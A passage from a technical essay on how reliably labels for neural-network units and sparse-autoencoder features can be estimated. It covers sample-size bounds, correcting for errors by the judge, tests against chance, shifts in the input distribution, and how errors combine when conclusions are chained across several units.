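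Pr(c* is in S) ≥ Σ (K choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(K−i), for i from 0 to k(S) − 1

The published theorem instead ends the sum at K − k(S) − 1, which must be a mistake. When all K rounds agree, that sum has no terms, so the guarantee is zero when it should be strongest.

Even with the sum corrected, there is a larger problem because the rounds are not independent samples from D. With K = 100, t = 95 and p = 0.9, the corrected formula gives a probability of 0.94 that S contains the right label, even though nine rounds in ten may go wrong. This would be reasonable for 100 independent datasets, because a label that wins one round in ten would usually get about ten votes. But the bootstrap datasets all come from the same original dataset. If most of the flamingos in it stand in water, "water" can win round after round. The vote shares are a useful measure of stability, but they are not probabilities that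 a label is right.

Yan and colleagues used 100 resamples for each neuron in ResNet-50, an image network. With Broden as the probing dataset, the most frequent label received on average 66.9% of the votes under CLIP-Dissect and 79.2% under Network Dissection. Covering 90% of the votes took an average of 3.1 labels under CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 under Network Dissection. The order reversed on ConvNeXt, with 53.7% for CLIP-Dissect and 27.8% for Network Dissection, so neither method is more stable in general. A stable label is also not necessarily informative, since a labeller that always answered "object" would get 100%.

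The procedure takes less computation than 100 separate searches would because the networks process the pictures only once. In a test of CLIP-Dissect, the procedure added about 30% to the running time.

The same technique can test a claim that particular neurons matter for some behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), includes it in a five-step check for such claims. They found that a small set of neurons can predict a behaviour well even when other sets also do.

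### Labels written after seeing the data

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent inputs. Neighbouring positions in a photograph usually show the same object, and words in an article share a topic, so a million positions from 1,000 photographs may carry little more information than 1,000 independent inputs. The safest sample size to use is the number of photographs or articles.

The union bound also assumes that the list of labels was fixed before anyone saw the sample. The list must include every label the search could have returned, even those it never scored. There are about 10³⁵ of Mu and Andreas's formulas with ten of Broden's concepts. Because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, the effective sample needed for an error of 0.05 rises from about 2,160 for single concepts to about 17,000 for these formulas. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*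 (2026) makes a similar correction for sets of autoencoder features selected after seeing the data, by counting all the sets of that size.

A language model that writes its own labels does not choose them from a list. One could take C to be all strings of up to 20 words from a vocabulary of 20,000, which would require about 40,000 effective inputs. Estimating precision for a unit that fires on 1% of inputs would then take four million inputs. This works only if each sentence has a fixed meaning, so that the judge's verdict on an input does not depend on which sample the label came from.

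A test needs far fewer inputs if the label is written from one sample and tested on another. The label is then fixed before the test, so |C| is 1 and 738 firing inputs are enough. If the labeller tests ten candidate labels and keeps the best, |C| is 10 and the number rises to about 1,200. If the labeller rewrites the label after seeing the results, the test data have become part of the search, and a fair test needs new data.

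Some studies still use the same data to describe a neuron and to test the description. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026), a language model describes a neuron from captions of the 20 images that activate it most. Two models then check the description against the same 20 captions. A high score shows that the description summarises those images well, but is not independent evidence that it fits others.

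Other studies write a label from one set of inputs and test it on another. *C²R* (2026) uses 15 samples to write a label and 15 unseen ones to test it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its two sets of passages from different articles, which also helps with the problem of shared topics. In that study, one language model writes the description, and another uses it to predict whether the feature fires on each test passage. The test includes up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't.

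Fifty passages of each kind give a rough estimate of precision. If the label fits 45 of the 50 firing passages, Hoeffding's inequality allows a true precision as low as 0.71. The Wilson interval, a less cautious approximation, runs from 0.79 to 0.96. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses it for proportions of this kind.

We learn much less about recall from the silent passages. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of passages, and the label fits all 50 firing passages tested and none of the 50 silent ones. By the 3/n rule, the label could still fit 6% of all silent passages. These would outnumber the firing passages six to one, so recall could be about 15% even though the label was right on all 100 passages tested.

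### Mistakes by the judge

All these bounds assume the concept values are correct. If the judge makes mistakes, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error those mistakes cause.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine crowd workers label each of 300 pictures for clear concepts such as "lizard". The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, someone who looked through 100,000 pictures containing 100 flamingos would correctly mark 87 as flamingos and wrongly mark about 13,000 others.

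Bayes' rule can combine several ratings, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and raters who are wrong 13% of the time, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. A majority vote would treat two "yes" ratings out of two as certain. The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so it doesn't help when an input, such as a plastic flamingo, fools all of them.

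The researchers first use SigLIP, an inexpensive image-and-text model, to estimate which pictures probably contain the concept, so that people don't have to look at thousands that don't. They show raters more of the pictures that should affect the correlation most, then weight each answer to correct for the uneven selection. This reduced the number of pictures needed about thirtyfold. Combining the ratings better, with SigLIP's estimate as the prior, cut the cost by another factor of about five. A study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

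The best labelling method in that study reached an average correlation of 0.19, while two methods based on language models reached about 0.12. The best method had learned its labels from SigLIP, which also selected the pictures and supplied the prior. It still scored highest with a uniform prior in place of SigLIP's, but SigLIP had selected the pictures for that comparison too.

If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct the final score instead of each answer. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge says yes when the concept is present, and q₀ the probability that the judge says no when it is absent. If the concept is present in a fraction θ of the firing inputs, the judge will say yes on a fraction

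p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the dog unit, with a true precision of 0.90, a judge who is right 87% of the time on both kinds of input would report about 0.80. The formula corrects this to 0.90. For "flamingo", with a true precision of 0.018, the same judge would report 0.143. The formula recovers 0.018 if q₀ is estimated at exactly 0.87, but an estimate of 0.85 gives a negative precision.

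Estimated rates sometimes fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) obtained three negative rates out of four on a film dataset with only three examples for estimating q₀. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language-model judges, obtained corrected accuracies above 1 in 30 of 35 cases.

The error rates must also be the same in the sample used to measure them as in the sample they are applied to. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample does not remove this assumption. The assumption is hard to meet for labels, because a judge who reliably recognises flamingos may be poor at recognising irony.

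*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which avoids dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1. PPI++ starts with the rate people found in a small sample and adjusts it by some fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on a large sample and on the small one. To use it on hidden units, people would have to label a separate sample of firing inputs for each unit.

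### Testing against chance

Several studies from 2026 instead test whether a unit has any association with a concept at all. *ConceptTracer* (2026) measures the association, then repeatedly shuffles the concept labels among the inputs and measures it again. If the original association is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is probably not due to chance. This test requires only that the inputs be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calculates its p-values from a formula, which requires the stronger assumption that association scores are independent across neurons. It then applies a Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound for p-values.

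Testing more labels requires more shuffles. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05 for one label. For 1,000 labels, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005, which takes 19,999 shuffles to reach. Repeating the entire search on each shuffled copy and comparing the best scores takes less computation. This comparison is fair because searching over many labels gives the real and shuffled data the same opportunity to score well by chance.

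Researchers can also test whether people or models see a common theme in a unit's inputs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a model that predicts protein structure. A judge sees four examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in five. With 24 to 54 trials per feature, 61 of 141 features beat chance at the 0.05 level, compared with about seven expected by luck alone. The paper sets a stricter threshold of 50% correct answers, which corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.001.

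Saying that a unit beats chance is a much weaker claim than saying it has good precision. The unit in the flamingo example would easily pass a test against chance, though its precision is 0.018.

Shuffling the labels also cannot show whether training produced the association. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the effect in an untrained language network, where some combinations of neurons correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, but others survive the correction and are just as strong in a random network as in the trained one.

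On the PAC reading, such a result does not make a label false. The comparison with random networks tests a separate claim, that the network learned to detect the concept.

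## The same unit on a different input distribution

A large sample from the park gate can give an exact estimate of the dog unit's precision there, but it doesn't guarantee the same precision anywhere else. Suppose an engineer moves the system, with the same detectors, weights and threshold, to a farm where visitors lead goats around. The scenes there have the following probabilities.

| | Dog present | No dog | Total |
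|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Unit does not fire | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At the farm, the unit fires in 20% of scenes, as it did at the gate. But only a tenth of the scenes where it fires contain a dog, so its precision has fallen from 0.90 to 0.10. Its recall has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50 because half of the farm's dogs are off their leads.

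The system may have no way to detect the change, because all eight combinations of detector values could occur with exactly the same probabilities in both places. The difference is in how often fur, four legs and a lead belong to a dog. None of the detectors measures that, so someone has to look at the scenes to find it.

The unit's firing is still some evidence of a dog. Dogs appear in only 4% of the farm's scenes, so a dog is two and a half times as likely as usual when the unit fires. At the gate, it was four and a half times as likely.

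### How much a label can lose

The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

d(D, D′) = max over events A of |Pr_D(A) − Pr_D′(A)|

For a table like the one above, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between matching cells. The sum is halved because probability that leaves one cell has to arrive in another, so the sum counts each move twice. Between the gate and the farm, two cells differ by 0.16 and the other two are the same, so the distance is 0.32/2 = 0.16.

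The validity of "if the unit fires, a dog is present" is the probability that the statement is true of the scene. By definition, the probability of this event can't differ between the two places by more than 0.16. The validity was 0.98 at the gate, so it must be at least 0.82 at the farm. It is exactly 0.82, the lowest value the bound allows.

Precision has much weaker protection because it is a ratio. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from "fires with a dog" to "fires without a dog". The firing rate stays the same, and

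fall in precision ≤ d(D, D′) / Pr(unit fires)

where the firing rate is the one under D. For the dog unit, this allows a fall of 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, which is what happened. For a unit that fires on 1% of inputs with a precision of 0.90, a distance of 0.009 is enough to bring the precision to zero. Two distributions that close are nearly the same: one could pair their inputs so that 99.1% of the pairs matched. The validity of the implication would hardly change either, going from 0.999 to 0.99.

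A rare unit's label can therefore fail on a dataset that looks almost identical to the one it was tested on. Comparing only the inputs on which the unit fires is more helpful. Precision on those inputs is again the probability of one event, so it can't change by more than the distance between the two sets of firing inputs. That distance is 0.80 for the gate and the farm.

The error bounds that Yan and colleagues derive do not cover this kind of loss, because they concern sampling from a single D.

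### One neuron, several corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows that a neuron in BERT, a language network from Google, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The neuron appears to have a clear theme on one collection of text and an unrelated theme on another, so a label based on one collection can mislead. Labelling directions instead of single neurons does not avoid the problem, because the same happens with directions.

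Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. First, BERT's values for sentences with similar content tend to lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Second, each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so in another dataset the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood, with a different topic. The researchers therefore distinguish global concepts, which hold across datasets, from concepts that hold on only one, and advise testing a label on several datasets.

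Later work has tried to avoid the illusion with more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote a particular next word, which are expected to behave more consistently than most. Its texts come from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these, which is only a small number. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

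In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether a model recognises a question as answerable. On data like those used to select the features, the best ones reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes, which are directions fitted to labelled examples. Results on other datasets varied. Several features and the probe did well on questions about equations, but the features and the probe did much worse on a dataset called Celeb. Linear probes, like autoencoder features, can therefore transfer poorly to new data.

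The same words can activate different features in different contexts. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a span of text fixed and changes either the context and presentation around it or small details such as punctuation and individual words. Across 27 autoencoders for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, changes of context or presentation shifted the active features more than the small changes did, on average, for all 1,000 prompts. A label such as "the word *bank*" can therefore be accurate in one kind of document and miss many cases in another.

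### The strongest activations are a distribution too

A labeller who looks only at the inputs that activate a unit most replaces D with a much narrower distribution. Suppose a unit fires on 500 of 50,000 photographs and the labeller looks at the top 20. Even if the label fits all 20, it might fit none of the other 480, in which case its precision over all 500 would be 0.04. The monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined is close to this case.

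Collecting more data makes the problem worse if the number of top examples stays the same. The top 20 photographs are 0.04% of a set of 50,000 but only 0.0004% of a set of five million.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020) recommends showing where the examples lie in the unit's whole distribution of values. Another remedy is to draw examples from every part of that distribution. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) does this for autoencoder features, taking equal numbers of examples from each activation decile before a language model writes the description. If each decile holds a tenth of the firings, this is a fair sample of all of them.

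But a single label may not fit a unit's whole range of values. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) splits each unit's non-zero values into five ranges and searches for a separate formula for each, in the manner of Mu and Andreas. The table below gives averages for the last layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Precision is the share of positions with values in the range that lie on the labelled part of the picture. A default label is one, such as "black or blue or grey", that the search also returns for untrained networks.

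| Range of values | IoU | Precision | Units with a default label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0 |

IoU and precision are highest in the lowest range, where the labels are least informative, because a combination of common colours covers much of any picture. Ignoring that range loses little, but a threshold that admits only the top 0.5% of values also excludes the middle ranges, which mostly have specific labels.

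In some units, the labels for the different ranges are related. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as its value rises. Unit 368, by contrast, responds to windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units polysemantic over the full range, with the rest firing for related things at every level, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% polysemantic at the highest values. Some of this increase comes from the method, since five labels are more likely than one to include unrelated things, and the judgements were subjective.

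A follow-up, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masked one range of a neuron's activations at a time and measured how the predictions changed. It concluded that networks use activations of all sizes, not just the highest, although the ranges with default labels mattered less than the others.

### Autoencoders and the text they learn from

The precision of any unit's label depends on the text used to test it. For a sparse autoencoder feature (a unit that a second network learns from a layer's activity), the text used to train the autoencoder also matters, because it helps determine which features exist.

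O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders trained on general text for the same language models. At the same level of sparsity, the medical autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variation in the models' values. Their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", whereas many of the general features tracked frequent but uninformative words. The researchers' explanation is that an autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and training uses them for whatever is common in the data. The comparison covers only medical text, so it doesn't show that the medical autoencoders would be better on other text.

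An earlier forum post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, describes a similar case in a small chat model. Researchers had already found a direction connected with the model's refusals to answer. An autoencoder trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, but a new one trained on chat data did better. Someone with only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

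Comparing autoencoders trained on different text requires a baseline, because autoencoders differ even when trained on the same text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each had 131,000 features, and the two shared just 30% of them. If a medical and a general autoencoder of this kind also shared 30%, the difference in text might have had no effect.

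The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of the same reference feature. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared features rose with more data from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9%. For another type, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% to 47.3%. In two of the three matched pairs shown, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely by chance. The runs therefore probably had the same starting weights, so the seed does not explain the difference.

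It can be hard to tell from the usual quality measures that an autoencoder was trained on relatively few tokens. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. Yet loosely matched features could have unrelated descriptions, such as medical topics for one and mathematical expressions and code for the other. In the closest pair, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives.

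Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations the autoencoder learned from. One method chose them at random, and the other chose activations far from those already picked, to cover unusual cases. At the smallest budget, the second method raised the average size of the activations by about 29%. Language models could describe its features better in 79% of matched comparisons, but its autoencoders reconstructed the original values less accurately. So features that are easy to describe can come from a sample that doesn't resemble the model's normal activity.

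Their theory gives conditions under which a smaller sample eventually yields the same features as a larger one. Both samples must represent the same distribution, there must be only one best set of features, and training must find it. With two different corpora, the first condition fails, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) accepts that the training data shape the features, but predicts that autoencoders trained on different distributions will share a core of features that are common in both. It compares them to human languages, which developed in different circumstances but have words for many of the same things. The theory's recovery result assumes that any two features sometimes occur without each other. If every goat in the training data wore a bell, the data could not separate "goat" from "bell", so even this result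 depends on D to some extent.

*SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one autoencoder for several language models, offers some support for stability. Its measures of how far the models share features stayed essentially the same on unseen Wikipedia text. But this test changed only the evaluation text, and it did not measure the accuracy of labels. To test the effect of the training text directly, one could train two autoencoders from the same initial weights on different corpora, then compare their overlap with that of two trained on separate samples of one corpus.

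### Is a meaning that changes with the data a meaning?

Some researchers take results like those for BERT as evidence against the labels. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) interprets the study as showing that none of the concepts found on single datasets reflects what the neuron encodes. The inference is natural because the neuron computes the same function on every corpus, so if its meaning belongs to the neuron, that meaning should also stay the same. Heindrich and colleagues likewise hold that interpretability methods can succeed only if they find abstract features that apply across domains.

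If a label only has to be true on some distribution, someone defending it can choose a distribution that makes it true. For example, on a dataset that contains only dogs, every unit that ever fires is a dog detector with a precision of 1.

Valiant's account gives the opposite answer, because its claim was always about one system in one environment. Identical smoke alarms above a toaster and in a library work the same way, but only in the library is a fire likely when the alarm sounds. The relation between the sound and fires differs between the two rooms, and a label describes that kind of relation. "Dog" at the gate and "goat" at the farm can therefore both be good labels for the same unit.

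The all-dog dataset is a smaller problem than it seems, because a precision of 1 there only matches the frequency of dogs. The unit's firing therefore adds no information about whether an input is a dog. Researchers can prevent subtler cheating by choosing the input distribution before they look for a label.

It is still reasonable in some cases to want a stable meaning, and the dog unit has one. The description "a furry, four-legged animal on a lead" has a precision near 1 at both the gate and the farm, provided that the detectors work, because it stays close to what the unit computes. But it is less useful to someone who wants to know about dogs. For a unit deep in a network, a description that holds on every possible input may have to be as complicated as all the layers below it.

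People who want to understand a network's mechanism have good reason to look for labels that hold across many distributions, and they can find them by testing labels on several corpora. A label that fails on a second corpus can still be accurate on the first. But if someone claims that the unit "encodes" the concept without naming a corpus, and readers take the claim to hold everywhere, the failure refutes it.

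### Which distribution to name

The training distribution is the natural choice for explaining why a unit exists, because those inputs shaped its weights. But if the network now receives other inputs, a label's accuracy on the training distribution is a poor guide to its accuracy in use. For an autoencoder feature, "training data" is also ambiguous, because the language model and the autoencoder usually learned from different text. A description of the feature should name both training datasets and the text used to test the label.

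If a decision depends on a unit's label, the label should be tested on the deployment distribution. A hospital that wants to rely on a neuron labelled "lung opacity" needs to know the neuron's precision on the hospital's own images. But deployment data may be private or may not exist yet, and they change. Valiant's definitions require the input distribution D to stay fixed, which is a doubtful assumption for a public chatbot, whose users can deliberately send it unusual inputs. Even when deployment data are available, an old result needs to be checked against recent inputs on which the unit fires.

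A deliberately broad collection makes units easier to compare and rare concepts more likely to appear. But it doesn't match any real environment, and its average can hide a complete failure in one part. If 90% of the scenes come from the gate and 10% from the farm, the dog unit's overall precision is 0.82, even though its precision at the farm is only 0.10. A forum note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, warns of a similar problem with the averaged effects of interventions.

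It is more informative to report the parts separately. Suppose part k makes up a share wₖ of some mixture, and the unit fires there at rate fₖ with precision πₖ. Its precision on the mixture is

(w₁f₁π₁ + w₂f₂π₂ + …) / (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

A reader who knows the unit's firing rate and precision for each part of the distribution can use the formula to calculate its overall precision for their own mix of inputs. If the camera spends half its time in each place, for example, the dog unit's precision is 0.50. Parts where the unit fires often affect the result more, so a small share of farm scenes would matter much more if visitors led goats past the camera all day. The formula fails if the reader's inputs include a kind that nobody tested, such as a street where people walk cats.

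For most uses, it is best to name the deployment distribution if it is known, and otherwise to report results separately for several named datasets. A label such as "dog, precision 0.90 at the park gate in June, 0.10 at the farm" is longer than "dog detector", but someone in either place can use it.

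## Drawing conclusions from several units

People often use one unit's label to draw a further conclusion. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the kind of claim each step makes. For example, if the dog unit's firing means that a dog is probably present, and a dog at the gate usually means that its owner is nearby, it seems to follow that the unit's firing means that an owner is probably nearby.

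### Adding up the failures

Suppose that "P implies Q" and "Q implies R" are each 0.9-valid on the same D. The conclusion "P implies R" fails only on inputs where P is true and R is false. If Q is false on such an input, the first step fails there, and if Q is true, the second step fails. Every failure of the conclusion is therefore a failure of one of the steps, and the union bound gives

Pr(P ⇒ R fails) ≤ Pr(P ⇒ Q fails) + Pr(Q ⇒ R fails) ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

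So the conclusion is at least 0.8-valid. More generally, Juba proves that if an argument is sound in ordinary logic and its premises fail with probabilities ε₁ to εₖ, its conclusion fails with probability at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. The premises must all hold on the same D, so one cannot add a failure rate from the park gate to one from the farm.

Without knowing more about D, we can guarantee only that a conclusion drawn from two 0.9-valid steps is 0.8-valid. For example, D could put probability 0.1 on inputs where only P is true, and another 0.1 on inputs where P and Q are true but R is false. If both steps hold on all other inputs, the conclusion is exactly 0.8-valid. Its validity can also be much higher, because R may be true when Q is false. The guarantee weakens with each added step, and ten 0.9-valid steps guarantee nothing.

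### Precision does not chain

People who label units usually care about precision, and no such rule holds for it. Suppose a network sees 10,000 pictures from a zoo. Unit P fires on ten of them, all of penguins. Unit Q, a bird unit, fires on 1,000, including nine of those ten. The concept R, "an animal that can fly", is present in 900 of the pictures on which Q fires but in none of the penguin pictures.

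| Claim | Inputs it applies to | Inputs where it is right | Precision | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If P fires, Q fires | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| If Q fires, the animal can fly | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| If P fires, the animal can fly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

Each step has a precision of 0.9, but the conclusion has a precision of zero because it fails on all ten pictures on which P fires. The union bound on the validities still holds. The two steps fail on 1 and 100 pictures, so the conclusion can fail on at most 101.

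Dividing the union bound by P's firing rate shows when precision is safe. If the steps have precisions π₁ and π₂, then

precision of the conclusion ≥ 1 − (1 − π₁) − (1 − π₂) × Pr(Q) / Pr(P)

If P and Q fire equally often, two steps of 0.9 guarantee 0.8. If Q fires twice as often as P, they guarantee 0.7. In the zoo, Q fires a hundred times as often as P, so the bound is far below zero and the two steps guarantee nothing. It is therefore risky to reason from a specific unit to a general one, but people like to reason this way, as when they go from penguins to birds to things that are true of birds.

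One can fix the argument by measuring the second step only on inputs where both units fire. The probability that Q fires and the animal can fly, given that P fires, is Pr(Q | P) × Pr(R | P and Q), which here is 0.9 × 0 = 0. But someone who has looked at those inputs could have tested P against R directly instead.

In *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples*, Juba (2016) avoids chaining by searching for a whole combination with high precision. In his example, a car's key has been turned but its engine is not running, and the task is to find a condition, such as "key turned and no fuel", that almost always comes with this fault and is not too rare. The algorithm starts with every AND of at most k attributes, deletes each one that is true in some example without the fault, and joins the rest with "or". If the attributes were firing units and the fault were "a dog is present", the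 result would be a combination of units that indicates a dog more precisely than any one of them might.

The search can keep an AND that never occurred in the examples, because no example contradicts it. Low wiper fluid together with bad tyre pressure can therefore end up in the diagnosis unless the algorithm also deletes combinations absent from the examples. The number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to how often the combination holds. The basic version also needs a combination without exceptions. A tolerant version accepts a few, but with n attributes combined k at a time, its failure rate can be about nᵏ times the best possible. With 100 units taken in pairs, a best rate of one in a million could become one in a hundred.

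### A thousand errors at once

Valiant considered systems with a very large number of units. If 100,000 units are each correct on 99% of inputs, the average number of errors per input is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000, whether or not the units err on the same inputs. If they all failed on the same 1% of inputs, the other 99% would have no errors, but if the errors are spread out, a typical input has about 1,000.

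Only a moderate number of predicates are true of any one scene. If 50 units fire correctly and nearly all the errors are false firings, about 19 of every 20 firing units are wrong. Some of the wrong units will contradict the correct ones, with "horse" firing alongside "dog", or "go left" alongside "go right".

A common remedy is to give each unit a numerical strength and let the strongest of the conflicting units win. Valiant objects that somebody has to derive the strengths, and that one ranking may not be enough to settle every conflict. He instead adds a second set of units, with one unit yᵢ for each original unit xᵢ. When yᵢ fires, it means that xᵢ is true and takes priority over the others that are firing. Each yᵢ is a threshold gate that receives all the x's. If x₇ should prevail except when x₂, x₅ or x₈ fires, the condition for y₇ is

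x₇ − x₂ − x₅ − x₈ ≥ 1

Each x is 0 or 1, so the left side reaches 1 only if x₇ fires and the other three don't. Every unit has its own list of units that override it, which allows arrangements that no ranking can express. For example, x₂ could override x₇, x₅ could override x₂, and x₇ could override x₅.

The overriding units also make mistakes. If x₂, x₅ and x₈ each fire falsely on 1% of inputs, they can wrongly silence y₇ on up to 3% of them, and a list of 50 such units could do so on up to half. Different weights can make y₇ harder to silence. With the condition x₇ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₅ ≥ 0.5, for example, x₂ and x₅ must both fire to silence it. Valiant wants the system to learn these weights from examples of correct decisions, so that they suit the errors that occur on D.

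The 100,000 gates, with 100,000 inputs each, have ten billion weights in total. To learn them, Valiant proposes Winnow, an algorithm that multiplies weights where older methods add to them. To learn an OR of k variables out of n, Winnow needs a number of examples proportional to k log₂ n. The gate y₇ is silent exactly when x₇ is silent or x₂, x₅ or x₈ fires, which is an OR of four conditions. With 200,000 candidate conditions (each unit firing and each unit silent), k log₂ n is about 70. As practical evidence, Valiant cites a spelling corrector with tens of thousands of variables that sometimes learned from fewer than 100 examples. For hidden units, annotators would have to supply the correct decisions.

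### Why errors need not build up through layers

A deep network can be accurate even when the union bound guarantees little about it. If the output of a twenty-layer system depended on twenty claims that were each 0.99-valid, the bound would guarantee a validity of only 0.80. But a unit trained on the actual outputs of the layer below can learn to allow for their errors, as the dog-walking gate could with the goats, and so still be accurate as a function of the outside input. Testing that gate directly against scenes measures its accuracy without adding up the errors of separate claims.

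A person who reasons from labels doesn't have this advantage. She treats a unit below labeled "dog" as a dog detector, whatever it actually does, so each inaccuracy in a label adds a separate error to her argument. The network may therefore be right about a scene when an explanation that combines its units' labels is wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, study the same problem in programs that reason in many steps. If each step has a fixed error rate ε, they estimate that all k steps succeed with probability of about e^(−kε), or 0.37 for 100 steps with a 1% error rate. This estimate assumes that errors are independent; without that assumption, the union bound gives no guarantee for those 100 steps. They propose reducing the error per step as the chain gets longer. A component called the critic runs the steps built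 so far on random inputs, checks each proposed next step on the results, and keeps only the proposals that pass every time. If the search finds no acceptable chain, the system answers "I don't know".

By their theorem, a chain of up to 100 steps, with 100 proposals at each step, needs about 24,400 sample inputs to keep the total error below 10% with 95% confidence. Half of that 10% covers the possibility that someone divided the problem into the wrong steps. The theorem also requires a reliable way to check each step, which for hidden units would again be an annotator.

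### Answering a query without writing down the rules

So far each premise has been an explicit statement with its own failure rate. Juba found a way to use knowledge from examples without ever stating it. The algorithm receives a query, a set of known rules, a tolerance ε and a list of m examples in which some values are hidden. It takes the following steps:

1. Set the number of permitted failures to εm, rounded down.
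2. For each example, fill in the visible values and try to prove the query from them and the known rules.
3. Count a failure if there is no proof.
4. Reject the query if the failures exceed the permitted number, and otherwise accept it.

Juba gives the example of an aviary. The known rules are that all the birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time sees which birds eat fish, but not which ones are penguins or can fly. The query is "this bird flies". If a bird doesn't eat fish, it isn't a penguin, so it flies. If it does eat fish, the rules don't settle whether it flies, and it counts as a failure even though it may be a heron, which can fly. Suppose that 576 of 600 birds don't eat fish and ε is 0.10. The 24 failures are fewer than the 60 permitted, so the algorithm accepts the query. It has used the rule that most of these birds don't eat fish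 without having that rule stored in its memory.

As calculated earlier, 600 examples are enough for a margin of error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05. If "the known rules imply the query" is not 0.85-valid, the algorithm rejects with probability at least 0.95. It accepts with probability at least 0.95 if some unstated facts would complete a proof and the visible values confirm all of them together in at least 95% of examples. If neither condition holds, it may give either answer.

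The facts only have to hold together often enough, so we can count the inputs on which at least one fails instead of adding their separate failure rates. If ten facts all fail on the same 1% of inputs, the combined failure rate is 1%, whereas the union bound gives 10%.

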